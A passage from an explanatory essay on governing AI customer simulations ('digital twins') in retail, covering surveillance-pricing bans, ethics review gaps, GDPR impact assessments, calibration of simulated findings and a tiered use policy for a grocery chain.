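Maryland, Connecticut, New Jersey and Seattle have also banned surveillance pricing, according to Smalley (2026) in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*. On 12 November, New York City's council voted 44 to 5 for a ban, and in *New York City Becomes the Latest City to Ban Surveillance Pricing*, EPIC urged the mayor, who had welcomed the vote, to sign it. The state legislature passed its own ban in June (Campbell, 2026, *NY lawmakers vote to ban ‘surveillance pricing,’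 but digital price tags survive*), but the governor had not signed it by mid-November. In October, the FTC, which had already studied pricing tools, ordered nine companies, including Walmart and Target, to explain how they use personal data to set prices.

The city's bill exempts "bona fide discounts and rewards that are legitimate and transparent", including loyalty programmes. That would protect a discount that every member gets, but it is a much weaker defence for a chain that secretly withdraws discounts from members whose twins predict they will tolerate the loss, because the exemption requires transparency.

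These pricing laws mostly apply when people pay different amounts, so the chain can still simulate all its members and then raise the shelf price for everyone.

### Why research ethics boards rarely see commercial simulations

University researchers who experiment on people normally have to ask an ethics board first. Boards at Yale and Columbia deemed the study by Velez and colleagues exempt from full review. A retailer that tried the same covert persuasion on simulated customers, then used the version that worked best on real ones, would usually not have to ask an ethics board.

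American rules on human research mainly bind institutions with federal funding, and they define research as work meant to produce generalisable knowledge. They may therefore not cover a company that tests its own refund page just to improve it. Even university involvement may not bring a review. In 2014, researchers from Facebook and Cornell University reported an experiment that had changed how much emotional content 689,003 Facebook users saw. Cornell's review board had decided it didn't need to review the project because Facebook had run the experiment itself.

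Simulation widens this gap because an ethics board asks what might happen to participants, and a simulated test has no participants. Any harm comes later, when the company uses the result, which it considers ordinary business. Bonagiri and colleagues therefore want organisations to treat high-risk simulations of people much like human research, even when the law doesn't, with an independent review that is more thorough when the risk is higher.

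Ethics boards are slow, and a supermarket doesn't need one to choose a slogan. These are reasons to review only a few tests, but they don't justify abandoning review. A reviewer could spend ten minutes on a slogan and several days on a plan to simulate how patients react to fear.

### Assessing a simulator before and after launch

Bonagiri and colleagues offer a five-part framework for judging how much power a twin gives the people who use it. Their examples come from a clinic and an office, but the framework also works for a grocer.

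| Part | What it covers | What the grocery chain should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | What the twin may do on the person's behalf | Nothing; its answers never count as a member's agreement |
| Autonomy | Whether it acts without instructions | Staff must start every test, so software can't try new offers overnight by itself |
| Access and control | Who may see, correct, pause or retire it | The member can do all four; marketing staff see only group results |
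| Accountability | Who answers for harm | A named manager, even if the vendor's model caused the error |
| Availability | Who gets the benefits, who can refuse, and whether the twin concentrates power | Members who refuse keep all their points and discounts |

For high-risk twins, they add ten requirements. These include layered consent, technical limits on new uses, tests for different groups, a way to contest results, and retirement of outdated models. Logs should record both the twin's answers and when an organisation relied on a simulation. If the chain closes a village shop after running a simulation, an auditor should be able to find out how much the simulation influenced the decision.

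They also want companies to check whether a twin measures what its label claims. A model might correctly predict that a patient will miss appointments, but label her poorly motivated when she actually has no reliable transport. The grocery chain's model could likewise label a member "impulsive" for buying ready meals late at night when she does so because she works shifts. An accuracy score wouldn't reveal either error, because both models predict the behaviour correctly.

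Their definition of high risk is too broad for a retailer. It includes any twin of a person that is used by an institution rather than by that person. That would put NatWest's chatbot test in the same category as a simulation that guides psychiatric treatment. The chain would do better to borrow the requirements and apply them according to how each test could affect members.

European law already provides a procedure for this, the data protection impact assessment. Article 35 of the GDPR requires a company to describe the processing, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, identify the risks to people, and set out measures to address them. The Article 29 Working Party listed nine criteria for high risk and advised that meeting two is usually enough to require an assessment. The chain's twins meet at least three, because they evaluate people, operate on a large scale, and use new technology.

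If serious risks remain after the safeguards, the chain must consult its regulator, which has eight weeks to advise and can take six more. Where appropriate, the chain must also ask the people concerned for their views, which the members' panel could provide. The chain writes the assessment itself and doesn't have to publish it, so a company that wants a favourable assessment can often write one.

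Article 35 also requires a company to review its assessment, at least when the risk changes. Greater accuracy changes the risk because it lets the company influence more people with the same number of tests. The chain may not notice an increase in accuracy, since a vendor can replace the language model behind the twins without changing the product's name. The contract should require the vendor to tell the chain about every replacement.

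CVS Health proposes a reporting standard in which each simulated finding comes with a confidence score from 0% to 100%, which the company compares to the p-value in statistics. The score combines the probabilities that the language model assigns to its own words with the simulator's record on past studies, and the organisation sets its own threshold for acting on a finding. CVS Health also recommends reporting accuracy for each customer segment and publishing regular audits of accuracy and bias.

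A confidence score for each finding would be more useful than the single percentages that vendors advertise, if the scores are *calibrated*, meaning that findings with 80% confidence turn out to be right about 80% of the time. An outsider could check this by comparing past scores with later results. The model's own probabilities may be a poor input to these scores, because a model can assign a high probability to a stereotype.

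The score also needs to account for staff picking the best result from many tests. If each of 100 useless messages has a 5% chance of passing as effective, five will pass on average, and the chance that at least one passes is over 99%. A report on the winning message should therefore state how many others the staff tried. Managers would still need to decide whether they ought to use a finding, since even a perfect score would show only whether it is probably right.

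### Cost, duplicated rules and harmless tests

Critics of more oversight can point to the time it takes. Suppose the chain runs 50 simulated tests a week, spends ten minutes checking each, and gives two of them a full ten-hour review each. That takes about 28 hours a week, which is manageable for a chain with 300,000 members but not for a small online shop. The GDPR allows one assessment to cover a set of similar operations, so a platform like Shopify could do most of the assessment once and share it with every shop.

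Companies also complain about duplicated rules. A wine coupon for a member in debt could raise questions under the GDPR, the AI Act and consumer law. Goodwin reported that sceptics expected the Digital Fairness Act to repeat existing regulations. The rules do overlap, but each has gaps. The AI Act's bans apply only if there is significant harm, Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions about an individual, and the proposed pricing ban applies only if the company knows the person is vulnerable. The chain can reduce the paperwork by keeping one file for each use that records how it meets the requirements of every law.

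The most serious objection to heavy rules is that they could discourage tests that help people. If a company must write a long assessment before testing its chatbot on simulated complaints, it may launch the chatbot untested. If simulating a price rise needs approval but trying it on real users doesn't, managers will skip the simulation. Oversight should therefore depend on what a company plans to do with the result, and a live test should get at least as much scrutiny as a simulated one.

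### What should trigger stricter control

It makes sense to tie limits on a simulator to its accuracy, because the expected gain from selection rises in proportion to *r*, but a company could avoid such a rule by never measuring accuracy. Inaccurate simulators also do harm, as Rite Aid's false accusations of shoplifting showed. And no single figure captures how accurate a simulator is, since the same twin may predict milk purchases well and reactions to a price rise badly.

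Bonagiri and colleagues propose the capacity to intervene as a trigger for limits and oversight, separate from accuracy. They argue that an accurate model of someone's weaknesses may be more dangerous than a poor one if the model's owner has a reason to exploit them. For a retailer, this means looking at the type of use, which is the easiest trigger to apply because staff know before a test whether they are checking a chatbot, choosing a slogan or setting a price. But uses in the same category can carry different risks, since "choosing a slogan" covers both oat milk and wine.

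Considering how sensitive the group is would flag the wine test. Children, people in debt and people with an addiction can lose much more from the same message. But the chain would have to identify these people, which means drawing the inferences it has promised to avoid. It can instead base the rules on the product, and apply stricter ones to every test about alcohol, tobacco, lottery tickets, baby milk or credit, whoever the customers are.

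The number of people a message reaches is easy to count, and a message to 300,000 members can do more total harm than one to 300. But rules based only on reach would leave a cruel message to 300 people with gambling debts almost unregulated.

The type of use should set a test's starting level of checks, because the chain always knows the use in advance. A sensitive product, a large audience or a rise in accuracy should then move the test to a stricter level. Low accuracy shouldn't move it to a looser one, because the chain would then face fewer checks for using a worse simulator.

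### The grocery chain's use policy

The chain could sort its tests into three levels. All of them assume that it has a legal ground and any consent it needs.

| Level | Uses | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | Testing the chatbot on complaints that members have lent; comparing slogans for ordinary products on segment personas | A ten-minute checklist and a log entry |
| Reviewed | Choosing offers for consenting members with their twins; simulating a general price change; any test about a sensitive product | An impact assessment, results by age and income, and a small trial with real members before launch |
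| Prohibited | Setting a member's own price or withdrawing her discount; asking about health, religion or politics; choosing a refund or cancellation page because people give up on it; simulating anyone who has refused | No exceptions for managers |

Someone outside the marketing and pricing departments should run the reviews and, like the members' panel, have the power to stop a test. The same levels should apply to experiments on real members.

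Six further rules deal with selection and accuracy:

1. Before a test, staff write down its purpose, what they will measure and how many versions they will try.
2. They don't choose a winner on sales alone. For the chatbot, they count correct answers and refunds that members were owed, never refunds avoided.
3. An employee reads the winning message and rejects it if it works by misleading or frightening people.
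4. The chain keeps the losing versions for a year, so that a reviewer can see what staff were prepared to try.
5. Every three months, and whenever the vendor changes the model, the chain compares simulated and real effects for past offers that the model hasn't seen.
6. If the correlation across messages passes 0.5, the chain reopens its impact assessments and moves slogan tests for all members from routine to reviewed.

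The 0.5 threshold is a judgement, and the chain can only estimate the correlation roughly. If it measures a correlation of 0.6 over 52 weekly offers, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.75. The chain should therefore act when its estimate passes the threshold, without waiting to be certain that the true figure does.
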